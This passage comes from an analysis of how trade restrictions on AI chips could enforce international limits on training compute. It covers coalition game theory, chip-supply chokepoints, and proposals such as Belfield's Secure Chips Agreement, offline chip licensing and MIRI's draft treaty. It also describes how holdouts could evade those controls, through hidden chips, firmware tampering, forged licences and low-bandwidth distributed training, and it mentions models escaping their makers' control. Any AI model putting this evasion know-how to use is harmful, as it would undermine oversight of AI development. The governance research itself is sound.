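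Hagen and Schneider (2017), in *Boon or Bane?*, add retaliation to a model of equal countries in which a tariff costs its target more than it earns the state that imposes it. In a coalition of k among N states, each member is in a tariff war with N − k outsiders. If it leaves, it is in a tariff war with the k − 1 members that remain. Tariffs give it a reason to stay only if it has fewer opponents inside than outside:

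N − k < k − 1, or k > (N + 1)/2

Among ten states, tariffs strengthen a coalition of six or more and weaken a coalition of five or fewer. The earlier example needs nine members because the pressure there also has to outweigh the cost of 6.

They then simulated a world economy of 15 regions and checked all 32,767 possible coalitions, with tariffs of 1 to 10 per cent and several estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. If outsiders could not retaliate and the damage was $12.50 per tonne, a 1 per cent tariff was enough to keep every region in. With retaliation, high enough tariffs could still hold together a coalition of all or nearly all regions, but having no coalition was also stable. The threshold size for a coalition was well above half of world GDP.

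At $25 per tonne and a 2 per cent tariff, starting a coalition alone would have cost the United States roughly $10 billion and China roughly $30 billion. In most scenarios, introducing tariffs would have broken up a coalition that was stable without them. Hagen and Schneider (2022), in *Small climate clubs should not use trade sanctions*, accordingly advise small groups against tariffs. Even a larger coalition can leave the world worse off, according to Hagen and Schneider (2021), because the lost trade can outweigh the environmental gain.

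These results apply only partly to chips. A tariff raises revenue and lets trade continue, whereas an embargo ends the sale. An outsider that makes no chips also has to retaliate through trade in other goods, so its power to retaliate depends on what else the members buy from it. The warning about small coalitions still applies to suppliers that rely heavily on an outsider for other trade.

### An advantage over rivals that hold back

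In the ten-state example, staying out saves a state 6 no matter how many others restrain themselves. This may be wrong for AI, because a state that trains models above the ceiling gains a bigger lead if more of its rivals stay below it. If an outsider gets an additional advantage g for each rival that restrains itself, the gain from joining becomes 2k − 15 − gk.

| Other members (k) | Gain if g = 0 | Gain if g = 0.2 | Gain if g = 0.5 |
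|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −15 | −15 | −15 |
| 7 | −1 | −2.4 | −4.5 |
| 8 | 1 | −0.6 | −3 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.2 | −1.5 |

When all nine others have joined, a state's gain from joining is 3 − 9g. If g exceeds 1/3, this gain is negative, and each state would rather be the only one outside, even though all the others refuse to trade with it. Universal membership is then no longer stable. A minimum participation clause can't fix this, because the problem is no longer one of coordination.

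The agreement becomes fragile well before that point. If one state leaves when g is zero, each of the remaining nine still gains 1 by staying. But if g is above 1/8, each of them would rather leave too, so a single departure could end an agreement that every state had been content to keep.

The ozone treaty's import ban shut non-members out of the markets they might have gained from members' restraint, and no state gained power over its rivals by making more CFCs than they did. An AI lead is valuable even without exports, because a government could use it for weapons, espionage or research at home, and an import ban would not prevent those uses.

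The figure of 1/3 comes from invented numbers and is not an estimate for AI, but the formula helps show what would lower g. An export ban on chips does so directly, because an outsider that can't assemble enough chips to exceed the ceiling gains little from its rivals' restraint. The ban therefore makes staying out less rewarding as well as more costly. This works only to the extent that the ban keeps chips out and the outsider has few already.

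Quick detection would also help, if members could resume training soon enough to limit an outsider's lead. They would have to keep chips and staff ready for that, but other members could mistake these preparations for a plan to cheat. A government that expects a model above the ceiling to escape its makers' control will place little value on being the first to build one, and its g could even be negative. Governments that see the same model mainly as a source of power will be harder to persuade to join.

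Members could instead raise the penalty. If each broken trading relationship meant a loss of 2 instead of 1, universal membership would remain stable until g reached 4/3. AI chips are only part of a state's trade, so a penalty that large might require a much wider embargo. Barrett warns that more severe punishments are typically less credible.

### Three suppliers and seven buyers

Chip production is concentrated in a few states, so suppose instead that three of the ten states make all the chips and the other seven buy them. Any one of the three could supply everybody. A buyer loses 9 if it can get no chips and still loses 6 if it joins, and g is zero again.

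If all three suppliers join and refuse to sell to outsiders, each of the seven buyers gains 3 by joining, whatever the other buyers do. The three suppliers are therefore enough to bring in everyone else. If only two suppliers and six buyers join, the agreement has eight members but can't bring in the last buyer, which can get its chips from the third supplier and is 6 better off staying out.

A single supplier may be enough if each of the three controls a different stage of production that every chip needs. That supplier would have to cut off the other suppliers as well as the buyers, for example by refusing to sell machines to any chipmaker that sells to outsiders.

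A minimum participation clause for a compute limit would therefore have to name particular states or count shares of chip production, because a simple count of signatures could be met without the states that matter. The Montreal Protocol had such a clause, which let it take effect only after ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's CFC and halon consumption in 1986.

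The threat to withhold chips gives suppliers little reason to join. A supplier that stays out still has its own chips, and it gains the customers that the other two turn away. Its advantage grows with each rival that stops selling, just as g does. It needs some other reason to join, such as fear of what a holdout might build, pressure from allies, or payment.

Research on unequal states supports the point about membership. Hagen and Schneider conclude that trade sanctions for the climate can succeed only if both Europe and the United States take part. In the data for their 2017 simulations, Europe had 26 per cent of world GDP and the United States 22 per cent, so sanctions by a coalition missing only one of them would fail even though its members had more than 70 per cent of world GDP. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free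 Riders?*, model two groups of countries with different fuel demand and climate damage. They find that an embargo can be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending on how much the groups differ. In some cases an embargo would hold the agreement together but the threat to impose it is not credible, though payments between countries can sometimes make it credible.

Neither model describes a supply chain in which a few states make something that all the others need. *The potential of trade sanctions to overcome the small coalition paradox* (Sesmero and Evans, 2022) reviewed studies of repeated dealings between states and found that they leave out sanctions within networks such as world trade. The example of suppliers and buyers is a reasonable extension of Barrett's theory, but it is supported by much less research than the case of equal states.

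### Barrett's doubts about strong sanctions

Barrett regards ozone as an unusually easy case, partly because substitutes were cheap and chemical companies had an interest in selling them. In 2008 he doubted that broad trade restrictions would work as well for climate change. One of his reasons is that governments expecting severe sanctions may weaken a treaty's obligations until nobody is likely to break them. In a compute agreement, they could do this by setting the ceiling far above any training run they planned.

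Sanctions also have to apply to members that cheat. If they fell only on outsiders, a state could sign the agreement, ignore it and keep its trade.

Barrett's other main concern is legitimacy, because somebody has to decide what each country owes and how harshly to punish it for falling short. He expects that blunt restrictions in support of an unfair agreement would lack legitimacy and might start a trade war. He recalls that when Britain brought climate change before the UN Security Council, many countries without a seat were angry because they wanted the matter to stay in the General Assembly, where every state has a vote. Ten equal states can all threaten one another, but when three suppliers face seven buyers, the buyers have no comparable threat to make. The arrangement that needs the fewest members is therefore also the most open to this objection.

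Barrett prefers separate, narrow agreements in which all members accept the same trade rule. With Kaufman and Stiglitz, he proposes an aluminium treaty whose members would switch to a cleaner production process and import the metal only from one another. Rich members would help poorer ones with the cost. Barrett and his colleagues distinguish this from import taxes that one country imposes on the rest, which they think may only invite retaliation. A chip embargo would resemble the aluminium treaty only if the supplier states also kept their own companies below the ceiling.

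## Which states control the production of AI chips?

American companies design nearly all advanced AI chips, and a company in Taiwan makes almost all of them. South Korean firms supply most of their memory, and a Dutch firm builds the machines that print their circuits. These suppliers mostly control different steps, so one supplier's refusal can stop production.

According to *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), producing an advanced chip takes more than 1,000 steps. Production of Nvidia's B300, which went on sale in 2025, includes the steps that matter most for cutting off supply.

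### What makes a step a chokepoint

A step with only one supplier is a weak chokepoint if a rival could replace that supplier within a year. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an essay by Dylan, a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute, gives three tests for a chokepoint. It should have few substitutes, so that buyers can't go elsewhere. Barriers to entry should be high, so that a new supplier would need many years or a great deal of money. It should also be hard to innovate around, meaning that no other technology gives the same result.

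If states are to enforce the limits, the first test has to count governments as well as companies. A government has a chokepoint if all the suppliers are in its country, even if they are five competing companies. If there are only two suppliers but they are in different countries, the two governments would need to cooperate to have a chokepoint.

### Design and design software

Nvidia designs the B300 but owns no factory that could make it. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia accounted for 65.5 per cent of the computing power that five leading designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, Google for about 22 per cent, AMD and Amazon for 5 per cent each, and China's Huawei for 3 per cent. American companies therefore designed about 97 per cent of the total.

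Buyers can choose among chip designers, but the US government has jurisdiction over nearly all of them. The barriers to entry are lower than Nvidia's market share suggests, since Google, Amazon and Huawei have all developed AI chips. Designs are also easier to copy or steal than machines because they are information. The United States can withhold finished chips much more reliably than it can keep others from designing their own.

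Engineers lay out and check a chip's billions of transistors with electronic design automation (EDA) software. The main suppliers are Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens, a German company whose EDA business is based in the United States. Khan counts this software among the chokepoints, along with licences for ready-made pieces of circuit design. But a company that loses access can still make the chips it has already designed, and may be able to keep using old or pirated copies of the software.

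American software and equipment also extend the reach of US law. The foreign direct product rule applies US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or software. Since chipmakers in other countries depend on both, the US government can claim control over many chips that never enter the United States.

### How EUV lithography works

Lithography prints a circuit onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A machine projects light through a patterned mask onto the wafer. A coating on the wafer, called photoresist, hardens or softens where the light hits it. The factory washes away the soft parts, etches the exposed surface with a corrosive chemical, strips off the remaining photoresist and starts again with the next layer.

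Finer patterns need shorter wavelengths of light. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres (nm) and can make chips down to the generation the industry calls 7 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm and make chips of the 5 nm generation and below. The B300 belongs to the 5 nm family, so it needs EUV. ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, builds about 70 a year, according to Dylan.

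To produce this light, the machine releases 50,000 tiny droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum, and a laser hits each droplet twice. The first hit flattens the droplet, and the second heats it to about 220,000 degrees Celsius, which makes it give off EUV light. The light source has more than 450,000 components. Only Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, can build it, and it needs lasers from the German firm Trumpf.

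Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine directs it through a vacuum using mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors are made of hundreds of layers, each only nanometres thick, and the German firm Zeiss is their only supplier. Even a very good mirror absorbs roughly 30 per cent of the light that reaches it. After ten mirrors, only about 3 per cent (0.7¹⁰) of the light is left, which is one reason the source has to be so powerful.

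A competitor would have to reproduce the work of all these companies and make the parts function together. Developing EUV is estimated to have cost tens of billions of dollars. Blueprints would not be enough, because ASML's engineers work in customers' factories and learn some repairs only by doing them.

ASML also owes its position to politics. After the US Congress cut funding for EUV research in 1996, Intel set up a consortium to continue it. Trade tensions with Japan kept out Nikon and Canon, the main Japanese lithography firms, while ASML received a licence. ASML then bought the leading American lithography company and became the only company in the industry with access to the US patents.

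Nobody has found a good alternative to EUV. Canon has invested for years in nanoimprint lithography, which stamps the pattern onto the wafer instead of projecting it, but the stamps wear out too quickly. EUV passes all three tests more clearly than any other step.

The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, but the US government could also restrict sales of ASML's machines, because ASML makes them under a licence from the US Department of Energy and gets their light sources from California. Germany may also have leverage through ASML's suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf. Dylan concludes from the US-Dutch talks on export controls that ASML gives the Netherlands little leverage over the United States.

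A low compute limit would make the EUV chokepoint less useful. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2020, was made with a 7 nm process that didn't need EUV. Its 16-bit speed is a little under a third of an H100's, so about 2,400 A100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days, the same time as 750 H100s. To keep a holdout from making chips like the A100, suppliers would have to withhold DUV immersion machines as well. ASML dominates that market but competes with Nikon, a Japanese company, so Japan would also have to take part.

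### Fabrication

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the B300's processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD rely on TSMC, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Huawei's chips, about 6 per cent of units in 2025, come from a separate supply chain.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that TSMC has about 90 per cent (range 85 to 95) of world capacity at 5 nm and below. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States have most of the rest. Khan explains that there are so few competitors because costs keep rising, large factories make each chip much more cheaply, and the know-how is concentrated in a few places.

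TSMC's competitors, with the remaining 10 per cent, have almost enough capacity to make the dies for all four big American designers of AI chips. Those designers took only about 11 per cent of the world's advanced processor wafers in 2024 and 2025, while phones, PCs and networking equipment used most of them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The competitors would have to drop their other customers and match TSMC's quality, which would be difficult. Still, an embargo by Taiwan alone might not last, so South Korea and the United States would need to join it.

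Most of TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, where the government can block their exports. TSMC is also investing in factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany, and chips made there will fall under local export law.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider it infeasible today for a holdout to build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because the factory would be too large and complex to hide. Secret production would become more feasible if the compute limit fell so low that simpler chips were enough to break it. Even then, they expect such a factory to be easier to find than the data centre that used its chips.

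### Memory and packaging

Each B300 carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), more than twice as much as Nvidia's earlier H200. The memory sits beside the processor, which would otherwise spend much of its time waiting for data. By the end of 2025, HBM made up about two-thirds of the component cost of the four American designers' chips.

HBM sales grew from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Most were by South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron. Micron reported nearly $2 billion of HBM revenue for the quarter that ended in August 2025. Epoch AI's estimates imply a world market of about $9 billion that quarter, which gives Micron a little over a fifth and the two Korean firms nearly all the rest.

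The shortage of HBM suggests that barriers to entry are high. All three makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects supply to stay tight through 2027. Major customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines. They would have little reason to do so if a newcomer could supply them. Memory makers also depend on ASML for EUV machines, which gives the Dutch government some control over this step too.

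Some companies, such as Groq, avoid the need for HBM by building chips that keep data in memory on the processor itself. But these chips mainly run finished models, and they would be a poor replacement for a holdout that wanted to train a very large one.

Packaging joins the processor dies to the memory. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), sets the dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring, because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them. TSMC controls essentially all CoWoS capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers took more than 90 per cent of it in 2025, though its post on the explorer gives 80 to 85 per cent after TSMC expanded.

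Packaging held back AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, until TSMC added capacity. Analysts estimate that capacity grew nearly fivefold in two years, from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. This suggests that the barriers are lower in packaging than in lithography, at least for a company that already knows the process. Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative of comparable scale or yield (the share of chips that work) for now. Packaging is therefore a chokepoint today, but probably a less durable one than EUV.

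### Server assembly

Server makers mount the finished chips on boards and add ordinary processors, networking and cooling. Taiwanese firms such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron do much of this work, competing with American firms such as Dell and Supermicro. Server assembly is not a chokepoint, because buyers have many suppliers and a capable electronics company can enter the business.

Chips are harder to follow when they are sold through server makers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Nvidia and other vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server maker. A supplier state that wants to know which data centre received a chip therefore needs the server maker's records as well as Nvidia's.

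### How many AI chips exist, and who owns them?

The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Together these chips had the computing power of about 20 million H100s, so the average chip was about as fast as an H100. These counts are already out of date. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total would pass the equivalent of 50 million H100s by the end of 2026.

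The count is an estimate based on company reports, analysts' figures and press coverage. For most kinds of chip, Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence interval extends a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central figure. The total includes chips that owners may since have retired and leaves out smaller designers' chips.

Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million (78 per cent) of Koopmanschap and Barten's total of 20.2 million chips to a particular company. Another 1.12 million were attributed to China, and the remaining 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. About 80,000 H100s are enough for a 10²⁷ run within a year, so a hidden violation is possible even at the low end of that range.

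It is much harder to find out where the chips are than who owns them. Epoch AI identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the chips, or about 3 million. It looked only for large data centres, and a government with inspectors and access to sales records should be able to find more.

A chip's owner and its user may also be different companies. Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that rents them out, and OpenAI and Anthropic own few of the chips they use. Inspectors would therefore need the cloud companies' customer records to identify who carried out a forbidden training run.

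Ownership of AI chips is concentrated in the United States. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Trade restrictions can't take away these companies' chips, but the US government could regulate the companies directly.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs and production data to estimate that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The Chinese share is well above the 5.5 per cent that the ownership figures imply, partly because the first estimate is based on where chips are and the second on who owns them. Smuggled chips may also contribute to the gap, since the ownership data excluded them until April 2026.

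Errors in such a database can be nearly as large as a holdout country's entire stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the group had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from the "Other" category, which inflated that category by around 1 million H100-equivalents. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* puts the total for all Chinese companies at the end of 2025 at about 1.16 million.

### How soon a supply cut takes effect

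Withholding finished chips works fastest, because the buyer's stock stops growing once the last delivery arrives. The buyer's working capacity may still rise for a few months while it installs those chips. Epoch AI assumes that chips enter use one quarter after they are sold, so it estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation.

A state that cuts off supply at an earlier step has to wait for the effect, because parts already past that step will still be made into chips. Epoch AI estimates that a processor wafer leaves the factory about ten weeks before the finished chip is sold, and that memory enters packaging about eight weeks before the sale. Installation takes another three months, so the number of new chips installed in data centres would first fall five or six months after wafers were withheld.

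Stockpiles can delay the effect further. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, including $8.8 billion of finished goods. Buyers also stockpile if they expect supply to be cut. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, before new US controls closed off that market.

Withholding chipmaking machines takes years to have its full effect, because factories can keep using the ones they have. A state with advanced factories keeps its current output but struggles to expand, while a state without them can't build any. Failing to expand is serious because the market is growing quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, a producer whose output stayed constant would have 40 per cent of its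 original market share after one year and 16 per cent after two.

Suppliers could shorten the delay by also withholding repairs and materials. Without ASML's engineers and spare parts, machines would break down and stay broken. Factories also use up photoresist with every wafer, and most of it comes from Japanese companies. Khan lists photoresist and masks among the materials the United States and its allies could withhold.

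None of these measures removes chips that a holdout has already installed, so an embargo is much more effective if it starts early. If a holdout's purchases had grown 2.5-fold a year, in line with the market, about 60 per cent of its chips would be less than a year old. An embargo one year earlier would have left it with about 40 per cent of its present stock.

A supplier state that wants to enforce a limit for long needs to withhold both chips and chipmaking machines. Otherwise the holdout can either keep buying chips from abroad or buy the machines and eventually make its own chips.

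The ranges in weeks below are Epoch AI's estimates of the time from each step to the sale of the finished chip, not counting any stockpiles. The other entries are rougher judgements.

| Chokepoint | Main companies | States with legal control | Time before denial is felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | United States | Immediately for deliveries, up to a few months for working capacity |
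| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | United States, possibly Germany | Years, since existing designs remain usable |
| EUV machines | ASML, with parts from Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer | Netherlands, with Germany and the United States through parts | Years |
| Machine repairs and materials | ASML, Japanese materials firms | Netherlands, Japan | Probably months |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC, then Samsung and Intel | Taiwan, then South Korea and the United States | 8–14 weeks |
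| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | 8–16 weeks |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | 6–10 weeks |

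## How would proposed AI agreements use trade restrictions?

No agreement between states currently limits AI computing power, so only researchers' proposals show how governments might enforce such a limit through trade. In the least centralized proposal, an international body would certify countries, and each government would restrict trade with uncertified ones. In the most centralized, an international body would have to approve every sale of AI chips.

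### Certified countries

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would set standards for regulating AI and certify the countries that met them. States would refuse to import goods made with AI in uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell AI hardware to those countries. A country would seek certification to keep its foreign markets and its supply of chips.

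In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) likens this organisation to the international bodies for civil aviation, shipping and money laundering. It would judge how a whole country regulates AI, whereas an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would monitor individual companies and data centres. Belfield regards the difference as one of degree.

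The standards could include a compute limit, but a body that assesses national regulation would probably have to rely on the country itself to discover a company that broke it. The import ban would also be harder to apply than a refusal to sell chips, because a product doesn't show how much compute went into the AI behind it, just as a circuit board doesn't show whether it was cleaned with CFCs.

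### Chips in exchange for inspections

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement copies a rule from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Parties to the NPT may export nuclear material only to states that comply with the IAEA's safeguards, its rules against military use. Members of the new agreement would likewise sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that took part in an International AI Agency and complied with its safeguards. They would also withhold the most advanced chipmaking equipment.

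The agency would write the safeguards and monitor compliance, at first remotely and perhaps later by inspecting data centres. A state that met the safeguards could import chips, and might also get help training its engineers and building computing infrastructure. A member that stopped complying would get no further deliveries. The agreement therefore meets Barrett's condition that sanctions should apply to members that cheat as well as to non-members.

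Belfield's proposal starts from a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP per training run, the level at which governments were beginning to examine runs more closely. Belfield expects the threshold to rise over time and sets no fixed ceiling on runs, though regulators might eventually have to approve each run above the threshold in advance. The proposal is vulnerable to changes in national law. It builds partly on a 2023 US executive order that the next administration revoked.

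American cloud companies, which rent out chips, would have to report large foreign computing jobs to their government, and members could share limited information about these jobs with one another. This could reveal that a non-party was training a large model, but it would not by itself forbid the training.

Belfield would build the agreement on existing export controls. A register of chips could begin with reports from only six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). If a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would be responsible. Inspectors would check chips at random. Belfield thinks this would probably be enough because a frontier training run needs so many chips.

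Whether random checks are enough depends on the limit. On the assumptions used earlier (16-bit numbers and 40 per cent of peak speed), about 8,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Inspectors would have a fair chance of noticing that 8,000 chips were missing, but they could easily overlook the loss of the 80 or so needed to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a year.

Belfield also argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile, because better ones soon make them outdated and a state without new deliveries can't compete at the frontier. This is a good argument if the limit rises with the frontier. It is much weaker if the limit is fixed, because China could probably exceed it with the chips it already has.

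Belfield expects the agency to consist of US allies, which would leave out China, probably the country best able to defy the agreement. Belfield accepts that China may see the arrangement as hostile, but argues that US export controls already cut China off from chips, and that the agreement would let it buy them again if others could verify its assurances. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might also object. Many states have complained that the NPT divides the world into states allowed a dangerous technology and states forbidden it, and Belfield expects the same complaint about chips.

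### Licences that outlast the sale

A third proposal, the "Compute Pause Button", would combine trade restrictions with controls inside the chips to stop training runs above a threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes it, mentions 10²⁵ FLOP for a run and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a cluster as figures that regulators often cite. Experts would meet regularly to revise the threshold, for example when a new model matched an older one with less computation.

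The trade measures are export controls on chips and chipmaking tools, alongside quotas on chip production. One model is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about forty governments agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technologies and each decides which exports to license. Unlike export controls, quotas also limit how many chips the parties' own companies can buy. An international body modelled on the nuclear or chemical weapons inspectorates would coordinate inspections and collect declarations from chipmakers and their suppliers.

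Cloud companies would have to check the identity and purpose of anyone who wanted to rent a large amount of compute. This rule would apply to customers at home and abroad, whether or not their governments had joined the agreement. Governments that joined would presumably gain a more secure supply of chips.

The most unusual element is "offline licensing", which gives each chip a budget of operations. Once the budget runs out, the chip shuts down or slows drastically until its owner obtains a new licence from a national regulator or a treaty body, which could refuse if the chip had been moved to a forbidden country. Export controls normally have little effect on a chip once it has been sold, but offline licensing would let suppliers stop chips that a holdout already owned.

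Al Ramiah and colleagues expect that a version in firmware, the software built into a chip, could be ready within a year. Well-funded owners might tamper with it or forge licences, and more secure hardware would take several years to develop. Older chips would also need the new firmware, which their owners could decline to install.

Belfield suggests another alternative to refusing all sales. Suppliers could offer chips with weak network connections to states barred from buying ordinary ones, because a buyer would struggle to join them into a large cluster. Al Ramiah and colleagues are sceptical of such limits, citing DeepMind research in which distributed training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and produced models of comparable performance.

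### MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP

The most detailed proposal is a fifteen-article draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting the development of AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. They expect the halt might have to last decades.

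The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, inspectors from both the United States and China must give written approval before training starts. Developers may use no more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and the draft would let people keep using them.

The rule counts every operation as at least one, even if it uses 8-bit numbers, so a developer can't lower the total by switching to shorter numbers.

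Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their peak speed with 8-bit numbers would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The threshold equals a TPP of about 253,000. The US rule on remote access applies only above a TPP of 12,000,000, about 47 times as high.

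Trade restrictions alone can't enforce a ceiling this low, because about 80 H100s could exceed it within a year and many states and companies already own more than that. The draft therefore uses trade restrictions to control new chips and has police and intelligence agencies search for existing ones.

### What parties could sell

Article VI sets different rules for chips and for the machines that make them, but the Coalition Technical Body would have to authorize and track each sale of either.

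| Goods | Sale to another party | Sale to a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Machines for making AI chips | Only if the governing council agrees unanimously | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips and the machines for making them | No restriction under Article VI | Only with authorization and tracking |

Scher and colleagues treat chipmaking machines more strictly than chips because a chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a factory can produce chips for many years. A country might join the agreement, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw. The council would have to consider this risk before approving a sale of machines, even to a party in good standing.

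The rule would give the council's two founding members, the United States and China, great power over other suppliers. While they were the only members, a Dutch sale of EUV machines to an American factory would need China's consent, and a sale to a Chinese factory would need American consent. Each could prevent the other from expanding its chip production, which might make the treaty more stable but would also make it harder for either to accept.

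Taiwan poses a special difficulty because it makes nearly all advanced AI chips but might be unable to sign the treaty as a state. Under the general rule, suppliers would then be expected to refuse to sell TSMC new chipmaking machines. Scher and colleagues suggest copying a nuclear arrangement in which Taiwan, though not a party to the NPT, accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

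The restriction on other advanced chips is much broader than an embargo on AI hardware because it covers chips made with 28 nm or finer processes, including the processors in modern phones and computers. A non-party would therefore risk far more of its trade than under Belfield's plan, which targets about one chip in 400,000. This gives non-parties a stronger reason to join, though Barrett's work suggests that such a severe threat is less credible.

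The draft would also require factories inside the coalition to stop making AI chips if the Technical Body can't track their output, and it would let the council cap the world's annual production. The cap is meant to allow enough production to replace old chips while preventing a stockpile that a member could use after leaving the coalition.

A non-party could still rent chips in a member country, where the Technical Body would check that nobody was using them for a forbidden run. The notes to Article VI suggest that members could also stop renting to non-parties or block their access to AI models, but the treaty text requires neither.

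### Two bodies and two vetoes

The Technical Body would run the system from day to day. Its director-general could change the training thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would also appoint the director-general, set the budget and decide on challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites.

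The council would act by consensus, and each member could veto the Technical Body's decisions. The council could also amend the treaty for every party without a vote of the others. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol requires the support of two-thirds of the parties even to speed up a phase-out. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would start without a seat, although their companies' sales would need approval. Scher and colleagues expect that states with particular leverage over AI development might join the council later.

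If the council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, order a party to give up chips or call for sanctions. But the consensus rule appears to let the two founders, the United States and China, each block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. Both would keep their own verification programmes and receive everything the Technical Body learned. Enforcement between them would therefore depend on whether each was willing to act against the other.

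The draft also allows states to act alone. A party with credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules may take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on hardware. Outside emergencies, it must first try other means, such as trade restrictions, sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The council reviews the action, and other parties agree not to retaliate if it meets the treaty's conditions. Non-parties, which may be the most likely targets, have made no such promise.

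A state that joined would gain the right to own and make AI chips under supervision without facing such action. Scher and colleagues suggest also offering security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure. A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and either surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these exit terms might fail, since North Korea left the NPT and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. Chips that need regular licences from several countries would be harder to use outside the treaty.

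None of the fifteen articles specifies how many states, or which ones, must ratify before the treaty takes effect. Barrett's theory suggests that this omission matters, because a supplier that joined early could lose customers to suppliers that had not.

### How common are trade restrictions in these proposals?

Koopmanschap and Barten compared the technical measures in eight proposals, including the MIRI draft and the Pause Button, which Koopmanschap co-wrote. The others are Scher and Thiergart's study of verification, a proposal by Aguirre, and four works by Miotti, Wasil, Harack and Baker, each with colleagues. The comparison excludes papers that mainly discuss institutions, which is probably why it omits Belfield's and Trager's work.

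| Measure | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips | Al Ramiah and colleagues; Scher and colleagues; Scher and Thiergart |
| Export controls on chipmaking machines | Al Ramiah and colleagues; Scher and colleagues |
| Caps on chip production | Al Ramiah and colleagues; Scher and colleagues |
| Export controls on other chips | Scher and colleagues |
| Limits on non-parties' remote access | Scher and colleagues |

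The last entry is lenient, because the MIRI draft mentions limits on renting chips to non-parties only as an option in its notes. If that option is not counted, none of the eight proposals would require members to stop such rentals.

Five of the eight proposals contain no export controls. This does not necessarily imply opposition to them, because some of the five deal mainly with verification. Six of the eight would track chip production, so suppliers' cooperation matters even to several proposals without export controls.

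Koopmanschap and Barten believe that tracking chips and controlling their transfer would be technically enough today to keep new chips under supervision. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first measure to fail as the limit on computing power is lowered. They leave out legal and commercial obstacles and objections based on sovereignty, so readers can't tell from their analysis whether supplier states would agree to such controls or maintain them.

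### Which decisions would states share?

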